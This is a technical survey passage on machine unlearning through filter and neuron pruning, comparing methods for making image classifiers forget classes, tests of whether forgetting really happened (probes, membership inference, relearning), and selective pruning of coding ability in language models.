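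Some of the classes a network learns don't help it with a new task. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, made a network forget 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then reused it to identify pet breeds. Its accuracy on the new task rose from 85.7% to 86.3%.

The surest way to make a classifier forget a class is to train a new network from scratch without that class. Researchers also judge faster methods against this retrained network. Retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took Jia and colleagues only 43 minutes. Retraining a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, which is still a small dataset, took 6.4 hours in Gong, Yang and Tang's *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025). Much larger networks take far more compute to train, and every new deletion request would require retraining again.

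### Scoring filters like words in a search engine

Wang, Guo and colleagues say they were the first to use filter pruning to guide unlearning, in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (2021). They had noticed that different filters contribute to different classes. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, for example, one filter in the thirteenth convolutional layer responded to heads and another to writing. The writing filter was active on images of airliners and digital watches but mostly inactive on cats and dogs.

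They designed their method for federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, train a shared network without sending their data to a central server. The server therefore has no images with which to test the filters. The method works like this:

1. Each device runs its own images through the network and averages every feature map to get one number per image. It then averages these numbers by class and sends only the averages to the server.
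2. The server combines the averages from all the devices, which gives it every filter's mean activation on every class.
3. It scores each filter for the class to be forgotten.
4. It deletes the highest-scoring filters from many layers at once.
5. The devices fine-tune the pruned network on their images of the remaining classes until it reaches a target accuracy.

The score in step 3 is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Search engines use it to judge how specific a word is to a document. A word scores highly if it is frequent in that document and rare in others, so "the" scores close to zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues treat each class as a document and each filter as a word. If $a_{j,c}$ is the mean activation of filter $j$ on class $c$, the two parts of the score are

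$$\text{TF}_{j,c} = \frac{a_{j,c}}{\sum_k a_{k,c}} \qquad \text{IDF}_j = \log\frac{1 + C}{1 + n_j}$$

The sum runs over all the filters in the layer, so TF is the filter's share of the layer's activity on that class. $C$ is the number of classes, and $n_j$ is the number of classes on which filter $j$ is at least as active as the layer's average filter. The score is TF multiplied by IDF.

Here is a made-up layer with three filters and three classes, in which the class to forget is "cat":

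| Filter | Mean on cats | Mean on dogs | Mean on trucks | TF for cats | IDF | Score for cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The three filters average 4 on cats, 3 on dogs and 4 on trucks. Filter A is above average only on cats, so its IDF is log(4/2), or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Filter B is the most active on cats, but it is above average on all three classes, so its IDF is log(4/4), or zero. The method would delete filter A.

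The class selectivity index ignores the size of a response, a weakness that TF-IDF avoids. A filter that fires only on cats, and only weakly, would get a TF-IDF score close to zero because it contributes almost nothing to the layer's activity. However, filter C, a truck filter, still gets a small positive score for cats because IDF raises the score of any specific filter, whichever class it is specific to.

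### Pruning nearly destroyed the network

Wang and colleagues tested four ResNets and four VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They pruned the top 5% of filters in the ResNets and 10% in the VGG networks for CIFAR-10, and 10% and 15% for CIFAR-100. They always removed the last class in the dataset's list. After pruning, all the networks recognised 0% of the test images from that class, and this was still true after fine-tuning. The accuracy on the kept classes shows what happened in between:

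| Network and dataset | Kept classes, before pruning | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 17.8% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 5.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 50.3% | 1.5% | 59.7% | 59.6% |

The final networks match the retrained reference on the kept classes and beat the original network, as expected with one fewer class to confuse with the others.

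Immediately after pruning, two of the CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet56 and VGG19, scored 11.11% on the nine kept classes. A network that labels every image as the same kept class would get exactly that score, because it would be right about one class in nine, and it would score 0% on the forgotten class. So the 0% immediately after pruning is not evidence that the method had found the filters for that class, because the score would also be 0% if pruning had broken the network in this way.

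An experiment on forgetting two classes supports the same conclusion. In a ResNet20, pruning for one of the two classes cut their average accuracy from 88.7% to 2.1%. Accuracy on the other class was therefore at most 4.2%, even before any pruning for that class. Accuracy on the eight classes the network was supposed to keep had fallen to 24.6%.

Deleting 5% of a network's filters did a surprising amount of harm, possibly because the algorithm joins the scores from all layers into a single list before pruning. TF is a share of a layer's activity, so it averages 1/16 in a layer with 16 filters and 1/64 in a layer with 64. If the method applies one cut-off to the whole list, it may remove too many filters from the narrow early layers, which serve every class. This would be another case in which combining data from different layers misleads, as it did in Amjad and colleagues' ablations.

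Wang and colleagues found that repairing a pruned network by fine-tuning took far fewer training rounds than retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10 the speed-up was 8.9 times for ResNet and 7.9 times for VGG, and on CIFAR-100 it was 9.9 and 8.4 times. In a few of the CIFAR-10 networks it reached 11.0 and 9.1 times. When Gong and colleagues ran the method on larger networks, it took about a quarter to a fifth of the time needed for retraining. They attribute the time it took to the damage from pruning, which takes a lot of training to undo.

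The method also worked when each device's images came mostly from a few classes. In the most extreme case, where all the images of a class belonged to a single group of devices, fine-tuning a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 took 181 rounds and reached 66.9% accuracy on the kept classes, compared with 113 rounds and 80.1% when the classes were evenly spread. An older method that adds noise to the weights took 1,110 rounds in the extreme case, and its network still recognised 19% of the forgotten class's images.

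### How much of the forgetting comes from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a network on data that excludes a class makes it forget that class, even without pruning. None of the fine-tuning images have that class as the correct label, so training keeps pushing the class's score down.

A short fine-tuning run is not enough to make a network forget a class, though. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned an intact ResNet-18 on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for two and a half minutes, and it still recognised 77.5% of the training images from the tenth class. They repeated this with a network from which they had deleted 95% of the individual weights, starting with the smallest, and it recognised only 26.4% of the images from the tenth class. Accuracy on new images of the kept classes was about 94.3% in both cases.

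The experiment deleted weights by size alone, without targeting any class, yet this made fine-tuning far more effective at erasing one. Jia and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for a related method, gradient ascent, which reverses training on the unwanted images. They argue that the possible gap between the resulting network and the retrained reference depends on how far the surviving weights moved during training, so a network with fewer weights has less change to undo.

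However, having fewer weights isn't enough to help a network forget. Jia and colleagues also tried iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between deleting weights and training on the full dataset, including the class to be forgotten. This produced the most accurate pruned networks but did not help them forget. Jia and colleagues suggest that the repeated training tied the choice of surviving weights too closely to the unwanted images.

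Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, provide a more direct comparison. Their method chooses filters with the class in mind. Each filter belongs to a group, together with the weights in other layers that have to go if it goes. The score for a group is, in lighter notation,

$$S = \frac{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{keep}} \rVert}$$

The numerator uses the gradient $\nabla$ to measure how steeply $L_{\text{forget}}$ changes with the group's weights. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the distance between the model's predictions on the class to be forgotten and an even spread of probability over all classes. The denominator is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the kept classes. A high score therefore means that changing the group would affect the class to be forgotten a lot and the others little.

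PruneForget has three stages and uses the score in the first two. It first trains the network with a penalty that shrinks high-scoring groups, while raising the loss on the unwanted class. It then deletes the groups with the lowest importance. A group's importance is the sum of its squared weights divided by $1 + S/\text{median}(S)$, where $S$ is its score, so the sum is divided by 2 for a group with the median score and by 4 for a group with three times the median. Finally, it fine-tunes the network, again raising the loss on the unwanted class.

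Tai and colleagues deleted half the filters in each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They also ran ordinary pruning, with the same three stages but no score for the unwanted class and no attempt to raise its loss. These are the averages over all ten classes:

| Method | Forgotten class, share misclassified | Kept classes, accuracy on new images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the class, then prune | 100% | 94.3% | 2,241 s |
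| Ordinary pruning | 100% | 94.7% | 989 s |
| PruneForget | 100% | 93.9% | 984 s |

Ordinary pruning removed the class as completely as targeted pruning did, and in the same time. Its output probabilities were slightly closer to those of the retrained reference. Each of the two training stages lasted 100 passes through the data and must have left out the unwanted class, since the network could hardly have lost it otherwise. With that much training, targeting the class made no difference visible in these figures.

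Tai and colleagues got nearly the same result in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. They asked the generator for pictures of a forgotten class and had a separate classifier label them. The classifier failed to recognise the class in 98.3% of the pictures after PruneForget and in 97.9% after ordinary pruning.

The results from Wang and colleagues therefore don't show that TF-IDF found the right filters. Their pruning damaged every class, and fine-tuning then restored only the classes in the data. Pruning other filters might well have produced the same result if the damage had been equally bad.

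It is also easy to get 0% accuracy on the forgotten class by deleting its output neuron. The network would still correctly classify every image of a kept class that it had classified correctly before. Chang and colleagues reject this shortcut because it only suppresses the answer. Accuracy alone can't show whether the earlier layers still hold information about the class.

### Pruning without further training

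The fairest test of a filter score is to prune the filters it selects and make no further changes to the network. Gong and colleagues did this. They scored each filter by taking the strongest response anywhere in its feature map, averaging it over images of the class to be forgotten, and subtracting the same average for all the other classes. A filter that averages 5 on cats and 2 on everything else would score 3 for cats.

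They weakened the top-scoring filters without deleting them, which they call soft pruning. If there are $N$ filters to prune in a layer, the method multiplies the weights of the $k$-th filter on the list by $1 - S_k$, where

$$S_k = \max\left(\lambda,\ 1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

With $N = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the top filter keeps 20% of its strength, the next keeps 40%, and the other three keep 60%.

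They also prepared the network in advance. During the original training they added a penalty for filters that resemble one another:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \lVert W W^{T} - I \rVert_F$$

Each row of $W$ holds one filter's weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every filter has length 1 and all the filters are orthogonal to each other. Two filters with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a penalty of 0, while (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a penalty of 1.13. The penalty is meant to stop several filters from sharing the same information, so that weakening a few of them removes more of the network's information about a class.

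Here are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with no fine-tuning after the pruning:

| Share of filters weakened | Decorrelated filters: forgotten class | Decorrelated filters: kept classes | Ordinary filters: forgotten class | Ordinary filters: kept classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.7% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| 3% | 16.1% | 91.9% | 76.4% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 43.3% | 89.6% |

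This is much better evidence that a class score can be used to find the right filters, because pruning alone, without retraining, did most of its damage to one class. Even in the ordinary network, the target class lost far more accuracy than the others. When Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment for all ten classes, the decorrelated ResNet-18 never recognised more than 1% of the target class, while accuracy on the other classes was between 87.1% and 93.2%. Three to five passes of fine-tuning raised accuracy on those classes to between 92.4% and 95.3%.

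The pruning took about an eighth of a second, compared with 73 minutes for retraining. But the pruning time excludes the original training with the penalty, so the method is less useful to someone who already has an ordinary classifier. On harder tasks, the pruned networks were also less accurate on the kept classes. A VGG-16 pruned this way was 62.3% accurate on the kept classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 69.5% for the retrained reference.

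The kept classes also relied on the weakened filters. Accuracy on those classes was 90.3% with the softer setting, but fell to 66.5% when the method set all the weights in the same 5% of filters to zero ($\lambda = 1$). Accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% with both settings.

Poppi, Sarto and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering*, let training choose the filters instead of using a fixed score. They froze the network's weights and gave each filter a separate mask value between 0 and 1 for every class. To make the network forget dogs, a user selects the "dog" row of mask values, and the network multiplies each filter by its value in that row. A single training run learns the rows for all classes by minimising

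$$\lambda_0 L_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_1 \frac{1}{L_{\text{forget}}}$$

plus a term that keeps most mask values close to 1. Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the class to be forgotten. Its reciprocal is large while the network still recognises the class and shrinks towards zero as the loss grows, so the pressure to forget eases off once the network has forgotten.

They tried this on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, where the masks cover the weights that feed the attention mechanism:

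| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | Kept classes, with masks | Forgotten class, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 79.7% | 9.3% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 64.4% | 1.5% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 82% | 69.2% | 9.5% |

The weights stayed fixed, so further training of the network cannot explain the forgetting. The method learned its masks from images of both the forgotten and the kept classes, which gave it more information than a score based on activations. It still lost more accuracy on the kept classes than Gong and colleagues' method did, perhaps because one run had to find masks for every class. It also doesn't delete the class in the sense a privacy law would require, because all the original weights remain and the user can restore the class by changing the mask.

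### Would other filters have done as well?

Nobody has settled this for forgetting a class. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues pruned random filters for comparison. A good test would prune the same number of filters from each layer in three ways (at random, by class score and by measured effect) and report the accuracy on every class before any fine-tuning.

Tai and colleagues replaced their score with random numbers only in an experiment on forgetting half of the training images, drawn at random from all classes. The reference network, which was never trained on those images, misclassified 7.6% of them. Networks pruned with random scores misclassified 5.3%, which suggests that they still had some of the images memorized. The error was 7.4% both with the full score and with its numerator alone, so accounting for which filters mattered to the kept images added little.

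This shows that a score can help with a difficult kind of forgetting, but the benefit may not extend to forgetting whole classes, where ordinary pruning already did as well as PruneForget.

The indirect evidence against choosing filters at random is stronger. Weakening random filters should harm all classes about equally on average, but weakening the filters Gong and colleagues chose mostly harmed one class. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation experiments, removing a few random units barely affected the targeted class.

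Ranking filters by measured effect has also worked well. Bau and colleagues used it to find the 20 units most important for recognizing ski resorts, and they needed no fine-tuning. We can't tell from this whether ranking by measured effect works better than ranking by activation, because Bau and colleagues used different networks, datasets and accuracy measures from Gong and colleagues.

Chang and colleagues estimate each neuron's contribution without removing it. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's score for a class and divides it among the neurons, working backwards through the layers. A neuron's share depends on its activation multiplied by the weight on its outgoing connection. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to the score, they receive three quarters and one quarter of it. Chang and colleagues find the neurons that repeatedly receive the largest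 shares on images of the unwanted class, then disconnect them in a single fully connected layer. They report that this removes the class and largely preserves the others without further training. Because a neuron's share depends on its outgoing weights, a neuron that responds strongly to the class but has no influence on later layers would not be selected.

### Why class scores can work when selectivity predicts importance poorly

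Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much its removal would hurt the network overall. To remove a single class, however, the ideal filter to delete is one whose loss greatly reduces accuracy on that class but barely changes average accuracy on the others. Some of the selective units that Kanda and colleagues deleted from AlexNet were roughly of this kind.

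TF-IDF and the activation difference also differ from the class selectivity index in two useful ways. They give more weight to strong responses, and they rank filters for one named class, whereas the index gives a filter the same score whichever class it prefers.

Pruning many filters at once also helps, because a method that takes the top 5% is more likely to remove a filter together with the redundant ones that could replace it. Gong and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation, since the same pruning worked much better in the network with less overlap between filters. If the network is fine-tuned afterward, the choice of filters doesn't have to be very accurate, because training can repair filters for the kept classes that the method damaged by mistake.

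Filters that serve several classes are harder to deal with. Poppi and colleagues used masks to link filters in a VGG-16 to each CIFAR-10 class. One filter was among the top ten for both dogs and horses, and another for cats, deer and dogs.

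## How can one tell whether a pruned classifier has forgotten the class?

Zero accuracy on a class does not show that a pruned classifier has forgotten it, because masking the class's output also reduces that accuracy to zero. There are four stronger tests: comparing the network with one retrained without the class, looking for traces of the training images, trying to predict the class from the network's internal activations, and measuring how quickly the network relearns the class. All four can mislead, especially if nobody checks how the retrained network would score.

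### Masking one output

*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) masks a class by setting the weights of its output neuron to zero and the bias to −10,000, so the network never picks that class.

The distance between the masked network and the retrained reference is the sum of two accuracy gaps, one on the forgotten class and one on the kept classes. For a ResNet-18, the total was 0.09 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. The paper's own method, UnAct, which weakens the channels that respond most to the class, scored 0.08 and 1.15. Masking did about as well as any of the three real methods tested, and it needs no images.

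Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that several published methods can work in much the same way. One fine-tunes the network on the unwanted images with random labels. When they let it change only the last layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others. When it could change the whole network, the figures were 0% and 92.9%.

In a well-trained classifier, the activations for images of a class cluster around their average, and the output weights for the class point towards that average. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from the cluster but left the cluster mostly intact.

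A pruned classifier's outputs alone cannot show that it has forgotten the class. If the last layer uses only the sum of two activations, the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the same output. More generally, *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that two networks can have different hidden activations and still agree on every output.

### Comparison with a retrained reference

A reference network retrained without the class also gets every image of that class wrong, but its mistakes follow a pattern. If it was never trained on cars, for example, it tends to classify them as trucks. Muizz and colleagues therefore compared the networks' predictions image by image on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes. The masked network matched the reference on 62.4% of the images and UnAct on only 31.4%, even though UnAct had come closest to the reference on accuracy. This comparison can expose outputs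 unlike those of a retrained network, but a masked network can match the reference well without having forgotten anything.

Retraining twice also gives two different networks, so a single retrained network is an unreliable reference. Yong and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 references on CIFAR-10 without one class. They compared the networks' last hidden layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images, up to a maximum of 1. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of references typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while the original network scored an average of 0.58 against the references.

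Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights most important to the unwanted class, raised this measure only to 0.60, even though the resulting network's accuracy was 0% on the forgotten class and 97.4% on the others. All seven methods in the study fell outside the references' range. A network inside the range could still differ from the references in ways this measure doesn't detect.

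Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, saw the same problem on a larger scale when they tested methods for forgetting 100 ImageNet classes. Every unlearned ResNet-50 was more similar to the original network than to the retrained one. The ranking of the methods also changed when the researchers compared activations instead of accuracy.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a network's outputs whether an image was in its training set. It works because networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on. In a common version, the tester trains a simple classifier that uses only the network's confidence to tell training images of the kept classes from new images. The tester then runs this classifier on the training images of the forgotten class and counts how many it labels as training images.

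A masked classifier can fail a membership test badly. *NOVO* (2025) reports that removing a class's output weights from an ordinary model trained on CIFAR-100 left a membership score of 97, compared with 2.1 for its proposed method.

The attack's score on a pruned network should be compared with its score on a reference network retrained without the forgotten images, not with zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Muizz and colleagues, the attack labelled 30.4% of the forgotten images as training images when it examined retrained references, but less than 1% for each of the three unlearning methods. The lower figure is a sign that the unlearned networks' outputs on these images were unusual, not that they had forgotten more thoroughly than the references. Gong and colleagues list an attack success rate of about 0% among the goals of their filter pruning, so their method may push the rate below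 what retraining would give. They use a different attack, however, so its score for a retrained reference may also differ.

Gao and colleagues leave membership inference out of their evaluation because it tests individual images, and they want to know whether someone can recover the whole class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, adapted the test to classes. They trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from a network's truck score alone, then applied it to pictures of cars. For networks retrained without cars, it classified 90.1% of the cars as trucks. For networks treated with SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the unwanted class, the figure was 6.5%. A network's outputs can therefore reveal that it once learned a class, even if it never predicts that class.

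### Linear probes

A linear probe tests the hidden activations. The tester freezes the network, removes its last layer and trains a new one on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. If the new layer recognises the forgotten class, the activations still separate it from the others. Masking leaves the activations unchanged, so a masked network gets the same probe score as the original.

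Researchers have used more than accuracy to test forgetting in deep networks almost since they began studying it. According to *DECAF* (2026), 2020 work by Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto and two other early papers showed that a probe can often recover what is left of the forgotten data.

Gao and colleagues used probes to test seven methods on three datasets. The table gives results for SalUn, random labels and two other methods. SCRUB trains the network to disagree with its original self on the unwanted class and agree with it elsewhere. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the unwanted class while training on the rest. The figures are for forgetting one class:

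| Network | Ordinary accuracy on the forgotten class, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Probe, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |

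The reference network, retrained without the class, scored 77.4% on the CIFAR-10 probe. Features that a network learns for other classes, such as fur or wheels, also help to separate a class it has never learned. SCRUB scored 74.8%, slightly below the reference, so its score does not show that it failed to remove the class, even though chance is 10%. Random labels and SalUn scored about 15 points above the reference. On CIFAR-100, the reference scored higher than the original network, so the probe could not reveal a failure by any of these methods.

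*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) makes the same point about raw probe scores and uses a difference score instead. A positive difference indicates that the network's features contain more information about the class than they would anyway.

The reference must also come from the same experiment. Yong and colleagues probed the same kind of network on the same dataset, but their retrained reference scored only 45.1%, while SSD scored 70.2%. SSD would pass against Gao's reference, but it fails against its own because it scores 25 points higher. Yong and colleagues made the network forget only aeroplanes, and they started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. They trained their probe for only ten passes through the data, which may have lowered its scores.

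A network can also score below its reference. Gao and colleagues tied each class's output weights to its average activation, so that a method could not succeed just by turning the weights away from that activation. Combined with a method called UNSIR, this cut the CIFAR-10 probe score to 31.2%, although the network still correctly classified 12.9% of the forgotten class's images without the probe. Such a network behaves differently from one that never trained on the class, but that may not matter to someone who only wants the class to be hard to recover.

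### Relearning

The last test fine-tunes the pruned network on a few images of the forgotten class and measures how quickly its accuracy on that class returns. A reference network retrained without the class has to learn it from those images alone, so a pruned network that improves much faster probably kept something useful for recognizing the class.

Muizz and colleagues mixed five images of the class with images of other classes in each training step. After ten steps on CIFAR-10, the retrained reference still recognised none of the class, while SSD was back to 68.1% and UnAct to 36.8%. On CIFAR-100, UnAct recovered more than SSD, reaching 83.6% compared with 40.2%, while the reference reached 1.2%.

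Including the other classes stops the network from giving every image the same answer. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it. SCRUB took four or five, but its accuracy on all the other classes had fallen to 0%, so its quick recovery is little evidence of what it remembered. SSD took 25 to 35 passes and kept about 80% accuracy on the other classes. Seven of the ten reference networks reached 90% after 44 to 48 passes, by which time their accuracy on the other classes was between 36% and 58%.

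Slow relearning doesn't prove that a network has forgotten, either. A network unlearned with a method called Amnesiac never reached 90% in this test, yet a probe recognised 74.7% of the class, far more than in the reference. The masked network is an extreme case because its bias for the class is −10,000. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 can raise that bias by at most 0.01 per step, so returning it to zero would take at least a million steps. Anyone who replaced the last layer could recover the class much sooner.

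*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) finds that existing relearning attacks often fail on image classifiers, even though images of the forgotten class still form a cluster in the activations. It therefore introduces an attack that uses the cluster directly. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests whether an attacker can recover a class using only the released model and synthetic images.

### A worked example

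Suppose a company wants its ten-class classifier to forget cats. It tries masking and pruning, and retrains a reference network for comparison. Before the relearning test, the company gives each network a new output for cats so that the mask cannot slow relearning.

| Test | Retrained reference | Masked network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cats | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on the other classes | 95% | 95% | 93% |
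| Cat pictures given the same label as by the reference | 85% (a second reference) | 62% | 45% |
| Training pictures of cats that membership inference flags | 25% | 95% | 5% |
| Linear probe accuracy on cats | 70% | 94% | 82% |
| Accuracy on cats after brief relearning | 2% | 88% | 40% |

The masked network has forgotten nothing, since its probe score is 94%, the same as the original network's. Pruning removed some information about cats. The pruned network's probe score is 82%, which is 72 points above chance but only 12 points above the reference network's 70%. The original network scores 24 points above the reference, so pruning removed half of that difference. The relearning result also suggests that the pruned network retained some information about cats.

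The pruned network's 5% in the membership test is 20 points below the reference, although it may look like the network's best result. This gap and the low agreement on labels suggest that pruning has distorted the network's answers on cats. If the company had looked only at accuracy, it would have chosen masking.

### How do pruning methods fare?

Gao, Yong and Muizz and their colleagues do not compare any method that deletes whole filters. The closest is UnAct, which on CIFAR-10 picks roughly the six most active of the 512 channels in the last block, multiplies their incoming and outgoing weights by 0.01, and repeats this for 20 rounds. This nearly deletes the channels, but a shortcut around the weakened weights still carries part of each channel's signal.

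UnAct passed the accuracy test but did poorly on the others. The pruned network gave unusual answers, relearned the class quickly and had activations from which a probe could still easily identify the class. Muizz and colleagues scored their probe by how often it ranks a random image of the forgotten class above a random image of another class. On CIFAR-100 this was 98.5% after UnAct, 98.1% in the original network and 95.6% in the reference. They conclude that UnAct suppresses a class without erasing it. The score stays high partly because a probe can amplify a weak signal. Gong and colleagues' soft pruning also leaves weakened filters in place, so it may have the same problem, but they list only accuracy, membership inference and speed as measures.

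The sparsity method of Jia and colleagues is also related to pruning. It pushes many weights towards zero during fine-tuning but, as Tai and colleagues point out, doesn't remove any. In the test of whether a network treats cars like trucks, the method scored 11.0%, compared with 90.1% for retraining.

Deleting filters would remove their signals, but other filters carrying the same information could remain. The kind of fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues use after pruning does not reliably remove information about the class from the activations either. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an intact CIFAR-10 network on all classes but one, the network's accuracy on the omitted class fell from 94.0% to 47.7%, but a probe still recognised 89.7% of that class's images.

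## Does removing selective neurons remove abilities from language models?

Removing neurons that are more active on one kind of text can badly weaken a language model's ability to handle that text, but it also tends to weaken its general ability somewhat. In the experiment closest to filter pruning, a model lost about 80% of its accuracy on code and 20% on other text. In a later experiment, removing neurons chosen by their estimated effect on the model's answers did much less harm to unrelated abilities, but it only weakened the targeted kinds of reasoning.

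### From classes to capabilities

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention block, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A standard feed-forward block computes

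$$f(z) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,z + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that represents the current token, and each entry of $\sigma(W_{in}z + b_{in})$ is the activation of one neuron. The block multiplies each neuron's column of $W_{out}$ by that neuron's activation and adds the results to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use as input.

An image classifier has one output per class, but a language model has no single output for coding. Brackets, numbers and the word "return" appear in both Python programs and ordinary prose, so masking a few outputs can't remove the ability to code. Coding also draws on logic and arithmetic, which people usually want a model to keep. Researchers therefore define a capability as whatever a model needs to do well on a chosen set of texts or tasks. After removing neurons, they compare how much performance drops on that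 set with how much it drops on others.

### Early tests

In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues described a "sentiment neuron" in a language model trained on product reviews. Its activation alone seemed to reveal whether a review was favourable. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested a classifier that used the model's neurons to judge sentiment. Removing the sentiment neuron made only a marginal difference and may even have helped. The classifier also did better with 100 random neurons than with the sentiment neuron. Other neurons clearly carried the same information, but these results don't show how removing the sentiment neuron would affect the language model's text prediction.

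In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ablated many neurons at a time in translation models and language models. They trained a simple classifier to recognise linguistic properties from the neurons' activations and ranked the neurons by their relevance to those properties. Ablating the top-ranked neurons hurt performance more than ablating the bottom-ranked ones. Because they measured performance on the whole task, the result shows that the top-ranked neurons were important, but not that the models used them only for grammar.

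### Pruning a model to remove coding

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding with a method they call selective pruning. It compares a neuron's activity on two sets of text. Their "forget" set was code from GitHub in various programming languages. Their "retain" set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. Each neuron's score was

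$$\text{score} = \frac{I_{forget}}{I_{retain} + \epsilon}$$

where $I$ is the neuron's mean absolute activation on a set and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. Another that averages 3.0 on code and 2.0 on general text scores only 1.5, though it is five times as active on code. The size of the response largely cancels out, as it does in the class selectivity index, so a neuron that barely responds to anything can still rank near the top.

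Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons in 50 steps of 2% each. At every step, they set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They then recalculated the scores of the remaining neurons, because a backup part of the model sometimes takes over when another part is removed. This worked slightly better than pruning the same number of neurons all at once.

The experiments covered four families of language model, with sizes from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. In the largest OPT model, made by Meta, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. The damage grew fairly smoothly as pruning went on, so the model never lost its coding ability while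 keeping all its other abilities.

They also measured perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. When OPT's perplexity on code had risen 64-fold (six extra bits of uncertainty per token), its perplexity on general text had doubled (one extra bit).

When Pochinkov and Schoots did the reverse experiment, trying to keep code and forget general text, performance on general text fell more than performance on code. This counts against the explanation that code is more fragile than prose, since any pruning would then hurt code more.

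The same method removed image classes much more cleanly. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, selective pruning lowered accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to 0% and accuracy on the other classes only from 89.8% to 89.4%. A membership inference attack flagged 3.8% of the forgotten images, close to the 3.2% for a retrained reference model. Rockets are a narrower target than coding. Language abilities were also harder to separate when they were more alike, as Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

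Models also differed in how well the method worked. This table shows the largest gap it achieved between the loss of accuracy on code and the loss on general text, in percentage points:

| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

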